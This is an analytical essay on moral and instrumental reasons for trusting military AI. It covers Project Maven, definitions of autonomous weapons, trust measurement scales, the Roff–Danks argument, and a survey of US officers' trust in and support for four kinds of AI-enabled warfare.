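# Moral and instrumental grounds for trusting AI in military decision-making

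## Two kinds of grounds for trusting a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, propose targets, plan operations and, in some weapons, choose a target and attack it. The people who work with these systems must decide how far to trust them, and their reasons fall into two broad kinds. An instrumental ground is a reason to trust a system because it is useful. The system may be accurate, it may help the mission, or rivals may have something like it. A moral ground is a reason to trust a system because its effects, its conduct or the practice of using it seems morally acceptable.

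A case from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into American targeting, shows how one kind of ground for trust can exist without the other. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for the casualty-recording group Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that his friends had been driving him home after they had spent the day working at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

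A commander in that position has an instrumental reason to trust the software if it finds vehicles that people overlook, as it did that night. The commander would have a moral reason to trust it if it helped keep strikes away from farm workers, or if a trained officer checked each detection against the law before anyone fired. If Barakat's account is right, the strike was a moral disaster even though the software performed well instrumentally.

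### What falls under each ground

The narrowest instrumental ground is accuracy, meaning that the system finds or classifies what it should and keeps doing so when conditions change. Contribution to the mission is a wider ground, because an accurate system can still be too slow or produce information nobody needs. Speed is a large part of Maven's appeal. According to the reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the programme, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, 2026). These figures measure throughput and don't show how many of the targets were correct. What counts as useful also depends on the mission. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, a philosophical paper, Wood (2026) imagines the same highly lethal drone used by two different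 forces. A regular army fighting an equal might find it very trustworthy, while peacekeepers might find it deeply untrustworthy.

Pressure from rivals is a stranger kind of instrumental ground, because the fact that an enemy has AI, or soon will, is a reason to want AI but no evidence that a particular system works. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian account of a Reuters story, reports that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become an official programme and wrote that it would give troops the tools to detect, deter and dominate adversaries.

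Moral grounds vary more than instrumental ones. Some concern effects, above all the number of civilians who live or die. How a system is judged on these effects depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast made for the US Army War College in about 2024 with Paul Lushenko and Adam Henschke, the philosopher Robert Sparrow observed that precise drone strikes look humane compared with saturation bombing, but less so if the alternative was to leave alone a target close to civilians. The facts are also in dispute. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the Airwars investigation, finds no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains secret, so nobody outside the military can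 settle the matter strike by strike.

A different moral ground is the system's own values or moral understanding, if it has any. Wood describes a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never registers whether civilians are nearby. Another system might strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint, and be more ethical for that reason. Wood is willing to call such a machine "ethical" while granting that the word is an awkward fit. Sparrow is not, because in his view machines can attack the right targets more or less well, but they will not feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain anything to a grieving family. Someone who shares his view can still have moral reasons to accept a military AI system, but those reasons must concern what it does or how people use it.

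The remaining moral ground is whether the practice itself is right. This includes whether a named person answers for each decision, whether lawful oversight is in place, and whether commanders have a duty to use a tool that would save lives. A practice can seem wrong even when its effects seem good. Henschke asks his listeners to imagine an invading force, perhaps on a humanitarian mission, that obeys every law of armed conflict while AI makes many of its strategic decisions. He expects that the civilians it meets would trust it very little. This is a philosopher's prediction without survey evidence, but it separates the objection to the practice from any objection to its effects, since nobody has suffered an unlawful attack.

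Some reasons for trusting a military AI system are both moral and instrumental. Sparing civilians is a moral duty, and Sparrow points out that AI that kills fewer of them might also help win over a population. Wood notes that combatants may lawfully use a weapon only if they can control its effects, so reliability, the most obvious instrumental reason, is also a condition of using the weapon rightly. When an officer approves of a system because it "reduces civilian casualties", that answer alone does not show whether the officer's grounds are moral or instrumental. A researcher would have to separate the two, for instance by describing a strike in which civilian deaths would not harm the mission.

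### Kinds of system, oversight and level of decision

The grounds that matter most depend on what the machine does and what it leaves to people. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends an action, and a human decides. Maven is a system of this kind. Palantir, which supplies its main platform, maintains that people select and approve the targets, according to tportal. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself. The Pentagon's definition, in a directive updated in January 2023, covers any weapon that can do this after activation without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or target groups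 that an operator has selected, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains.

These definitions depend mainly on the operator's role and hardly at all on technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. A crude weapon can therefore count as autonomous while a very advanced targeting aid does not. Writers often describe levels of oversight as a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, or "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Contrary to a common assumption, the American policy directive did not require a human in the loop or use the phrase, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the directive's 2023 update.

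With decision support, a moral ground for trust can rest on the officer who decides whether to act on the system's recommendation, though it is unclear how much of a safeguard that officer provides. GZERO Media recounts Manson's description of an army targeter who began as a sceptic, changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. With an autonomous weapon, no one makes that decision at the moment of attack, so the moral ground rests on the commander who launched it and on the weapon's ability to tell a fighter from a civilian.

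Trust also depends on whether a decision is tactical or strategic. Tactical decisions concern a particular fight, such as whether to hit a given vehicle. Strategic decisions concern the aims and overall conduct of a war. Most public argument has been about machines that kill, but Henschke expects AI to make decisions more often at the strategic level, with humans carrying them out. Sparrow doubts that orders on the scale of "win this war" should be given to AI. An officer could reasonably trust a system at one level but not the other, because a record of spotting vehicles is poor evidence of good judgement about when to invade.

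### Trust, support, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust here means a willingness to be vulnerable to a system based on expectations about it. This follows a common definition by Rousseau and colleagues (1998). *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card for British defence project teams, uses the same definition. The card also summarises an argument by Heather Roff and David Danks that predictability is not a sufficient basis for trusting weapons that adapt to their surroundings.

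A person can support a military AI system, in the sense of approving its adoption or use, without trusting it. Lushenko says that his research with Sparrow found this among senior American officers. In his view, military culture has taught them to back capabilities they distrust, because the top ranks regard AI as decisive for staying more lethal than an adversary. Pressure from rivals can therefore produce support even where it cannot produce trust. Approval can also lag behind moral judgement. In a survey about drones, not AI, that was open to every chaplain in the US Army, Lushenko found that respondents might think a strike legitimate and yet support it less.

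Reliance means acting on a system's output. It shows in behaviour, and questionnaires measure it poorly. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, notes that self-reported trust corresponds imperfectly with actual reliance. Manson's targeter relied on Maven every time he clicked. It is less clear whether he trusted it, because a person with a long queue and no time to check may accept a recommendation when there is no alternative.

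All of these describe people, whereas trustworthiness describes the system. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research organisation, defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions. When employed correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it will dependably employ it correctly. The third condition is the most demanding. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. However good its software, that car cannot be trustworthy, because people are bad at doing this. The definition allows for both moral and instrumental grounds, since "undesirable things" can include unlawful killing as well as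 missed targets.

Henschke insists that trusting a system is different from the system deserving trust. A system may deserve more trust than people give it, or far less, and no survey of attitudes can show which. He adds that the word "trust" sounds favorable, which hides how often people misplace it. Drawing on work that treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, he wants armed forces to train people to question AI, much as they have trained them to know when to question an order. The goal is usually called calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs. People can fall short of it through automation bias, which is following a machine's output when it is wrong, or algorithm aversion, which is rejecting the output when it is right. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* gives evidence of the danger of undeserved trust. In its two simulations,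 the machine's advice was random, but participants' accuracy in identifying threats fell by about 20% after they heard it.

### Measuring the two grounds

Much of the research measures trust by asking people about it, and whether researchers can tell the two grounds apart depends on the form of the question. An officer who answers "6 out of 7" to "Do you trust this system?" might mean that it finds tanks, or that it will not mark a school as a target. Wood thinks any single rating of this sort is flawed because it combines qualities that can affect trust in opposite ways. Scores that combine answers to different kinds of questions have a similar fault. The "Trust in AI" score in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of West Point cadets, combines a statement that organisations use AI unethically with others about finding AI exciting and wanting to use it in daily life.

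The best-known attempt to score the grounds separately is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by the psychologists Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle. They began with 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness and asked participants to place each between "capacity trust" and "personal trust". They expected two clusters and found four (Malle and Ullman 2023, *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*). The form they released has 16 items, each rated from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very") (Ullman and Malle 2019, *MDMT*). Eight measure capacity trust, including "reliable", "predictable", "skilled" and "competent", and eight measure moral trust, including "principled", "has integrity", "sincere" and "candid". The researcher averages each set of eight, so a targeting aid could score 6 on capacity and 2 on moral trust. *Tactile interaction with social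 robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) describes a 2020 version with 20 items, which adds a benevolence subscale with words such as "kind" and "considerate".

Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* tested whether people's ratings divide this way, using 759 adults recruited online. Each read about a robot, rated it, then learned that its behaviour had changed and rated it again. In one story, an airport security robot chose travellers for pat-downs and, a month later, disregarded the airport's procedures in doing so. Ratings of "reliable" and "capable" qualities rose and fell together, and so did ratings of "ethical" and "sincere" ones, which supports a split into two. But news about one quality also moved the ratings of others, and Ullman and Malle claim only partial support for their model. In later work they report correlations between subscales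 that are often above 0.5. People who think well of a machine in one respect tend to think well of it in the other, so high scores on both do not show two independent reasons for trust.

The MDMT lets respondents mark an item "Does Not Fit", and many do. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a study of people playing a game with a small humanoid robot, found a mean of 41.4 for these answers on the moral items and 5.2 on the performance items. Since the scoring treats these answers as missing, a moral-trust average comes disproportionately from people willing to think of a machine as moral. The moral items also cover only the agent's character. An officer who trusts a targeting aid because a lawyer reviews every strike has a moral ground, but the MDMT has no item that records it.

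*The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* (Hadlington, Binder and colleagues, 2023) presents the Attitudes toward AI in Defense scale, which measures public opinion and covers both effects and practices. The respondents were 1,590 adults from an online panel, not a sample of military personnel, and were surveyed on 5 and 6 April 2022. They rated 29 statements that completed the phrase "The use of AI in Defense could…", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Statistical selection reduced the statements to 15. Nine describe positive outcomes, such as "save lives" and "be used to speed up critical decisions", and six describe negative ones, such as "make errors leading to collateral damage" and "be used unethically by those in power". Answers to the two sets were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. Men and women alike averaged between 3.5 and 3.8 on both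 sets, so many people evidently expect AI in defence to do both good and harm.

The scale measures expected outcomes, not trust or reliance, and it sorts them into good and bad rather than moral and instrumental. Saving lives and speeding up decisions therefore count towards the same score. The final scale leaves out the two most openly moral statements in the original pool, that AI in defence could "be morally wrong" and could "raise serious ethical issues". The first was dropped because answers to it correlated with both factors, and the second because answers to it had too little in common with answers to the other statements.

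## The argument that reliability alone cannot ground soldiers' trust

Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that a good record is not enough reason to trust an autonomous weapon. They distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on judging that something is predictable or reliable, and it suits artifacts of every sort. A soldier trusts a rifle in this way because it has fired when it should. The other is the trust people place in each other, which depends on understanding a person's values, beliefs and dispositions. In slides on the same argument, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust requires knowing what the trustee will do and works only in known situations, while thick trust requires knowing why the trustee will do it and extends to new situations.

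Roff and Danks argue that soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment, because a rifle's behaviour depends only on its mechanism, but need thick trust in one another, because battle changes quickly and no training can cover every situation. A truly autonomous weapon adapts to changing situations, so soldiers cannot predict it as they would a rifle and need thick trust in it too. But the way armed forces now buy weapons, train with them and deploy them gives soldiers no chance to develop that trust. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy will mean less trust, at least in the near future, a result they call paradoxical.

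### A rifle, a comrade and a weapon at a roadblock

Suppose a patrol guards a road at night with orders to stop armed vehicles. A bus approaches at high speed. The passengers are fleeing shelling, and nobody in the patrol has trained for this.

The rifle poses no new problem, because it fires when the soldier pulls the trigger and she decides whether to shoot at the bus. She cannot talk to her comrade across the road, but she knows that he takes risks to avoid killing bystanders. She can reasonably expect him to wait for a second look, although she has never seen him face a speeding bus.

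The patrol's autonomous weapon may have stopped every armed truck in its trials, but a soldier on the patrol cannot tell from that record how it will respond to a speeding bus. It might treat the speed as a sign of attack or the shape of the bus as a reason to hold fire. Firing may kill the passengers, while holding fire may get the patrol killed if the bus carries a bomb. To predict which the weapon will do, she would have to know what it prioritizes.

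Danks makes the same point about a simpler order in *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in Increment. If he told a robot to clear a room of hostile forces, he would not know in advance how it would move through the room or what it would classify as hostile.

### Predictability in tools and in weapons

Predictability is enough for a soldier to trust a rifle partly because other people have already settled the moral questions about it. A soldier can predict exactly what a landmine will do and still refuse to lay one. A weapon's predictable effects must also be acceptable, and an army's lawyers and buyers usually judge whether they are before the weapon reaches the soldier. Thin trust in a tool can therefore have a moral ground that the soldier accepts on other people's judgement.

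Roff and Danks's claim that autonomous weapons will be unpredictable is easier to defend because it concerns only machines that respond to changes in context and make plans that go beyond an immediate goal. They describe such machines as probably near-future. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon also covers much simpler machines, some of which soldiers may be able to predict quite well, and the argument does not apply to them.

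Even within the narrow class, some kinds of unpredictability matter more than others. Whether Danks's robot goes left or right around a table matters far less than whether it counts a surrendering man as hostile. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unpredictability affects how, when and where armed forces may use such weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about them. For example, a commander might use one for only an hour, in an empty stretch of sea where little can change.

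Confining a weapon to situations it can handle works only if someone notices when the situation has changed. In Danks's view, developers are very good at making AI reliable in particular contexts but less good at making it recognise which context it is in. He mentions that pieces of tape on a stop sign can make the perception software in many self-driving cars read it as a speed limit sign, and he expects adversaries to try very hard to set up similar deceptions in war. The claim that a weapon is unpredictable is therefore strongest for one that works among civilians against an enemy who studies it, and much weaker for one with a short task in an empty place.

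### Trust without motives

Even if the weapon is unpredictable, soldiers may not need to trust it as they trust a comrade. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) hold that people can trust an AI system without attributing any intention or morality to it. Positive expectations about its behaviour may be enough. They acknowledge that many definitions of trust require goodwill as well as competence, and that some critics therefore refuse to use the word for machines. They choose a looser sense because policy documents and computer scientists already use one.

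Balis and O'Neill write about AI in command decisions and set the ethical and legal questions aside, so their paper is not a direct reply to Roff and Danks. They think reliability is not enough, and that commanders must also trust the system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and above all the organisation around it. Roff and Danks agree that a good performance record is insufficient, but they would add knowledge of the machine, whereas Balis and O'Neill mainly emphasise people and institutions. Institutions can do nothing for the patrol in the seconds before the bus arrives, but they could have helped earlier, when somebody decided to post the weapon on a road that refugees might use.

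Other writers think the missing element is transparency. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a literature review, stresses that autonomous weapons need to be both reliable and transparent. Wood replies that trust has never required transparency, since people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. He thinks familiarity matters more. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

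Familiarity with someone's values can also destroy trust. If the soldier at the roadblock knew her comrade to be reckless, she would understand him well and trust him less. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, build this into a formula that starts from Roff and Danks's distinction. One agent's trust in another for a given action is

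T = αR + βK

where R is trust from the other's past reliability, K is trust from knowledge of the other, and α and β are weights. With no past record to go on, R can be zero and K must do all the work. To calculate K, they count the values the two agents share for that action and subtract the number of the truster's values that conflict with the other's.

Suppose the soldier values protecting the patrol, staying hidden and sparing bystanders. The weapon is set to protect the patrol, stay hidden and fire early, and firing early conflicts with sparing bystanders. They share two values and conflict on one, so K is 2 − 1 = 1. On balance the soldier trusts a weapon that may kill everyone on the bus, because the formula gives staying hidden the same weight as sparing lives. The model also assumes that each agent's values are explicitly programmed, but a weapon that has learned its behaviour from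 data has no explicit list of values.

Thick trust is also not necessarily moral trust. The soldier might want to know the weapon's priorities only to be sure that it will not shoot her. Even if reliability is not enough for trust in an unforeseen situation, the additional ground need not be moral.

### Sparrow's objection to machine ethics

Robert Sparrow denies that machines could themselves provide a moral ground for trust. In the War College podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, he says he is hostile to the idea that anyone can "automate philosophy". In his view, humans do ethics and make the morally fraught decisions, and machines might carry them out. A soldier relies on a comrade to feel regret, face the prospect of a trial and give the bereaved an explanation, all of which Sparrow finds missing in machines. Someone who would be haunted by killing the passengers, or who might have to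 answer for it in court, has reason to hesitate beforehand.

Conventional weapons such as rifles also feel no regret, and Sparrow's objection does not show that every use of an autonomous weapon is wrong. In *Robots and respect*, he grants that the usual criticisms do not prove that such weapons are inherently unable to distinguish legitimate targets from others, or rule out ethical uses in certain constrained roles. His deeper worry there is about why soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, a rule he thinks does not rest on consequences alone.

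Engineers have been more hopeful. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, report "meaningful inroads" towards military robots that adhere to moral standards, "however defined". This is closer to Sparrow's position than it looks, because a robot could keep to a standard that people had chosen for it without doing ethics in his sense. Roff and Danks describe autonomous weapons as neither mere tools nor moral agents, and they deny that such weapons have human beliefs, desires or reasons. The thick trust they describe therefore seems to require a weapon with stable and knowable priorities, but not a conscience. Some soldiers may want a conscience as well, and officer cadets have expressed doubts about a robot's morals.

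The point about standing trial can also be disputed. Sparrow has argued elsewhere that nobody could properly take responsibility for what a fully autonomous weapon does. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) argues that these weapons are morally permissible and that responsibility is not the crucial moral question.

### The trust of a host population

Thomas Simpson had earlier argued against robot armies on grounds of trust. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a critique of official talk about trust, notes that armed forces want their own personnel, the public and allies to trust military AI. Simpson is concerned with civilians in a country where an army is fighting insurgents. He holds that the army cannot win without their trust, and that merely predicting what soldiers will do is not the kind of trust it needs. Civilians must be able to rely on soldiers to take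 them into account, which in his view usually means expecting soldiers to act from good character.

Simpson argues that robots cannot act from such a motive, and that their rule-following will sometimes produce perverse results where a person would have used judgement. If engineers ever did build a robot with real motives, people would come to care for it and hold it responsible, and sending it to die in a soldier's place would no longer be a moral gain. Simpson adds that because robots are expendable, a government that risks only machines can leave at any time, and civilians will know this. He welcomes the conclusion, because a war in which one's own side loses lives is more likely to remain a last resort.

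A published reply disputes both parts of this argument. It argues that civilians can seldom see a soldier's character, because orders, rules and the threat of punishment shape what soldiers do. Much everyday trust also doesn't depend on character. A car owner trusts a mechanic because he is competent and his job carries obligations, whatever his motives, and civilians might come to trust robots in a similar way. Robots might even earn that trust by immobilising insurgents whom human soldiers would have killed. An army that loses no lives also faces less pressure at home to withdraw, so civilians might equally see its use of robots as a sign that it is committed to staying.

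An acknowledged weakness of the reply is that people do not usually feel betrayed when a machine fails, so trust in today's robots may amount to little more than reliance. How civilians would react is an empirical question, and both sides are largely guessing. Sparrow, whose guess is closer to Simpson's, thinks that a soldier at a checkpoint would do real damage to relations with the population by saying that a computer had sent him. If Simpson is right about what wins such wars, an army has an instrumental reason to care whether civilians have moral grounds for trust.

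### Handlers, joint training and a new way of buying weapons

The claim that current practice prevents thick trust dates from 2018, and armed forces can make it false by changing their practice. It still had some support in 2021, when King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* found that trust in such systems was underdeveloped among the armed forces and that there was little research on it. In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published guidance, JSP 936, which requires suitably qualified staff, designs that operators can understand, and assessment throughout a system's life, according to the card *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*. These requirements are partly what Roff and Danks want, but the card's summary mentions no requirement for a weapon to train alongside the unit that will fight with it.

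Roff and Danks propose three changes and suggest that armed forces may need all of them. The first is to give the weapon a handler, a specialised soldier with a role like that of a military dog handler. The second is to train the weapon with the full unit, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The third is a new development and acquisition process, so that everyone involved understands the weapon and its uses.

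Wood describes the handler's job in the most detail. The handler would be present while developers train the AI, study the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system. In the field, the handler would answer for what the system did and would have to halt a strike that put too many civilians at risk. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood offers this as a sketch and acknowledges where the comparison with dogs fails. A fault in networked software can spread across many machines at once. Handlers may also grow too attached, and he cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. A software update could also change behaviour that a handler had spent months learning.

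Relying on a handler also means that the rest of the unit trusts the weapon only through the handler. Training the whole unit with the weapon would address this, but it would take time and require a weapon mature enough to take part. Roff and Danks also observe that training cannot include every situation. The change in acquisition requires the most from people outside the unit. Danks wants developers to tell users where a system will work and where it probably won't. He also wants a human to make a go or no-go decision before each mission, because it may be impossible to recall the system once the mission has begun. Roff pointed to the role of organisational culture in an interview with the Carnegie Council, warning that operators will not use even the best machine as its designers intended if their organisation has not prepared for it and trained them.

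### Whether testing could reveal a weapon's values

Wood thinks soldiers can judge an opaque system capable and reliable if it does its job in tests across a great many conditions. If it also holds back whenever targets are unclear or the expected harm to civilians is high, he thinks they might reasonably judge it ethical. He has more doubt about sincerity, because handlers may dismiss a machine's signs of sincerity as programming.

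On this view, soldiers would learn a weapon's values by watching what it does, and thick trust would seem to be thin trust with more data. But a test record mainly supports predictions about situations like those tested. Suppose two weapons held fire in every trial with civilians nearby, one because it detected people and the other because it had learned to ignore parked vehicles, and all the civilian vehicles in the trials were parked. Their test records would be identical, but the second weapon might fire on a moving bus carrying civilians.

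Testers could tell these two apart by adding a moving bus, and could then look for the next hidden difference. Each round would reveal more about what the weapon responds to, but no number of rounds would cover everything an enemy might try. Soldiers similarly learn about each other by watching how people behave in training and under strain, but they can assume from the start that a comrade has roughly human fears and reasons. Roff and Danks warn that these concepts may not fit an autonomous weapon, especially one that learns. A soldier therefore learns less about a weapon from ten good results than about a person.

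Trust based on such testing would be a form of prediction, but it could still have a moral ground. A soldier who expects the weapon to spare the bus might trust it because she cares about the passengers themselves or because she wants to keep the district on her army's side, and her prediction would be the same in either case. The tests could not establish that the weapon has a conscience, and if Sparrow is right, it doesn't have one.

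## American officers and cadets on four kinds of AI-enabled warfare

Philosophers can work out what soldiers would need before they could reasonably trust an autonomous weapon, but finding out whether soldiers do trust such systems requires evidence from them. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, ran a survey experiment with officers studying there and at the Naval War College. He published the results that November in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). The officers generally distrusted AI-enabled weapons, but their level of distrust depended on what the AI decided and who oversaw it. They also supported one kind of AI-enabled warfare significantly more than they trusted it.

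The American military draws its future generals and admirals from these colleges. Lushenko deliberately included many majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, who had years of training in targeting. Many had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones. He expected them to be more sceptical of AI than junior officers who grew up with digital technology. They were a convenience sample, meaning the people he could reach, and do not represent the American military or either service. Lushenko does not report how many took part, so the precision of his percentages is hard to judge.

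He defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected in pursuit of shared goals. This is narrower than a willingness to be vulnerable, and it is almost entirely instrumental. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a separate experiment at the same colleges on nine features of AI systems. In it, Lushenko says explicitly that trust in his sense depends on expected performance, not on whether conduct seems rightful. The officers may have understood trust more broadly when they answered.

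### The design of the experiment

Lushenko varied whether an AI-enabled capability made tactical or strategic decisions and whether humans or machines oversaw it. The combinations give four types of warfare, each with a name from the military literature.

| Type | Decisions | Oversight | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Tactical | Human | People control machines in a fight, for example to destroy an arms cache |
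| Minotaur | Tactical | Machine | Machines control people in a fight, from foot patrols to groups of warships |
| Mosaic | Strategic | Human | AI forecasts enemy moves and proposes strategies, and people supervise |
| Singleton, or "AI-general" | Strategic | Machine | AI has wide freedom to direct how a country fights a war |

Lushenko randomly assigned each officer one scenario to read. Four groups each read about a different type of AI-enabled warfare, while a fifth, the baseline group, read a scenario that did not vary either attribute. All the officers then rated their trust in the capability and their support for it from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Because the assignment was random, Lushenko can attribute differences between the groups to the scenarios, within the limits of sampling error.

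### The idea of the minotaur

The military analyst Paul Scharre coined "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines, as a centaur's human head directs its horse's body. One of his examples is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. It can find and fire at them on its own, but army doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

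Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict that in much of land and naval warfare machines will do the thinking and people the physical work. They compare this arrangement to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Their main reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can combine feeds from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to identify enemy vehicles almost at once, but most robots fail in mud, snow and forest, and clearing a building still requires people. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software tells workers what to collect and where it is, and they could not find the goods without it because it also decides where everything is stored.

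Machines could end up in command of soldiers without any army deciding to put them there. If an infantry headset marks a distant figure as a threat, automation bias makes the soldier likely to accept the warning, and overruling a system with a better view of the battlefield may put the whole squad at risk. Sparrow and Henschke expect that soldiers will come to treat such advice as orders. By the same reasoning, some systems classed as centaurs may already be minotaurs, if the person who must approve each shot almost never refuses. Sparrow and Henschke suspect this is true of the gun system that Scharre offers as a model.

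Their moral case for minotaurs rests mostly on the effects of using them. A machine that tracks everyone's position can prevent friendly fire, and one that finds targets sooner exposes fewer of an army's own troops to danger. If the army's cause is just, there is also a moral reason to want it to win. All of these reasons require the machine to work well, so the moral grounds for trust here depend on the instrumental ones.

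Sparrow and Henschke consider moral objections to minotaur warfare, in which machines command human soldiers. A machine that sends soldiers to die might treat them merely as tools, or hold arbitrary power over them because it cannot give or answer reasons. Bereaved parents may have nobody to blame. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. They expect the law to hold someone higher in the chain of command responsible. They still feel that something is wrong with giving machines this authority, because it seems to express the idea that machines matter more than people. They do not resolve the conflict between this feeling and their replies. An officer who shares the feeling could object to a minotaur force on moral grounds even while expecting it to win every battle.

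Lushenko uses "minotaur" more narrowly than Sparrow and Henschke, whose "ultimate minotaur" is a force under an AI general. Lushenko classes such a force as singleton warfare. He also describes machine oversight in two ways, as machines controlling human soldiers and as "killer robots" that choose targets with little or no supervision. An officer might accept a drone that selects its own targets but refuse to take orders from a computer, or the reverse. A single rating for minotaur warfare cannot distinguish between these views.

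### Trust and support compared with the baseline

Lushenko found that officers who read about singleton warfare gave trust ratings 18.8 percent lower than the baseline group's, while those who read about mosaic warfare gave ratings 10.5 percent lower. Both differences were statistically significant. But when Lushenko estimated how much each type changed the probability that an officer would trust the system, only singleton warfare had a significant effect. The evidence that officers distrust mosaic warfare more than the baseline is therefore weaker.

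Support for singleton warfare was 18.3 percent below the baseline, with about the same statistical significance as the fall in trust. Support for minotaur warfare was about 6.5 percent above the baseline and higher than for any other type. Lushenko does not report that this rise was significant, but he does report a significant difference between officers' support for minotaur warfare and their trust in it.

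Lushenko concludes that officers consistently prefer human control of AI. The trust ratings for strategic decisions point that way. Mosaic and singleton warfare differ only in who oversees the machine, and officers' trust was about eight points higher for the type with human oversight. But the tests he describes compare each type only with the baseline, so the gap between the two could be due to chance. At the tactical level, officers' support does not fit his conclusion, because it was highest under machine oversight.

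Lushenko thinks the officers' attitudes match a remark by Kenneth Payne of King's College London that "warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists." An officer might think so because a machine that picks targets can build up a long record for others to check, whereas a country fights few wars and no two are alike. Senior commanders may also still be able to change course after a tactical error, even one that is terrible for the people it hits. If an AI has set the strategy, there may be nobody above it in a position to notice that the strategy is wrong.

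The results also depend on what officers in the baseline group imagined. If they pictured something familiar, such as the Reaper drone, which can fly on autopilot while people make the targeting decisions, they were in effect rating a kind of centaur. The other groups' ratings would then show how officers felt about departures from current practice rather than about AI compared with no AI.

### The trust paradox

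Scholars call support that exceeds trust a "trust paradox", and Lushenko finds it mostly in attitudes to minotaur warfare. He thinks the officers supported this kind of warfare because they expected a military advantage. Armies can attack a target sooner after finding it if no person has to approve it, and senior American leaders believe that how quickly they can do this will decide a war against a near-equal opponent. The results fit his explanation, since the extra support appeared where decisions are fastest.

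Anyone who expects AI to win battles seems to expect it to perform well, which is what Lushenko means by trust. So his explanation works only if officers think a system can be worth having without being dependable. Suppose software chooses targets ten times faster than a human staff but makes a serious mistake on one target in every twenty. A commander might want the army to have it, because an enemy with similar software would otherwise strike first, but still be unwilling to rely on it for any particular strike.

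Lushenko also suspects that officers may feel institutional pressure to embrace kinds of warfare that go against their own preferences. He describes minotaur warfare as the basis of new army and navy concepts. His 2026 paper adds that the wish to give socially acceptable answers is probably strong in armed forces, where leaders set the norms that subordinates follow.

Pressure to favour AI in general would not explain these results, because the officers were willing to reject singleton warfare. Pressure to favour minotaur warfare in particular might, but it is uncertain whether the services were exerting any. Sparrow and Henschke examined planning documents on unmanned systems from the Pentagon, the army and the navy, and concluded that they describe centaur teams. If they are right, officers who wanted to please superiors by following official plans should have favoured centaurs most. Officers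 may instead be influenced by what generals say about speed and lethality. Conformity could also raise both stated trust and stated support, in which case it would not create a gap between them.

The officers may instead have understood the two questions differently, taking the one about trust to be about the machine and the one about support to be about whether the United States should have it. An officer might support fielding a system because soldiers need to test it before they can trust it. A 3 for trust also may not reflect the same strength of feeling as a 3 for support.

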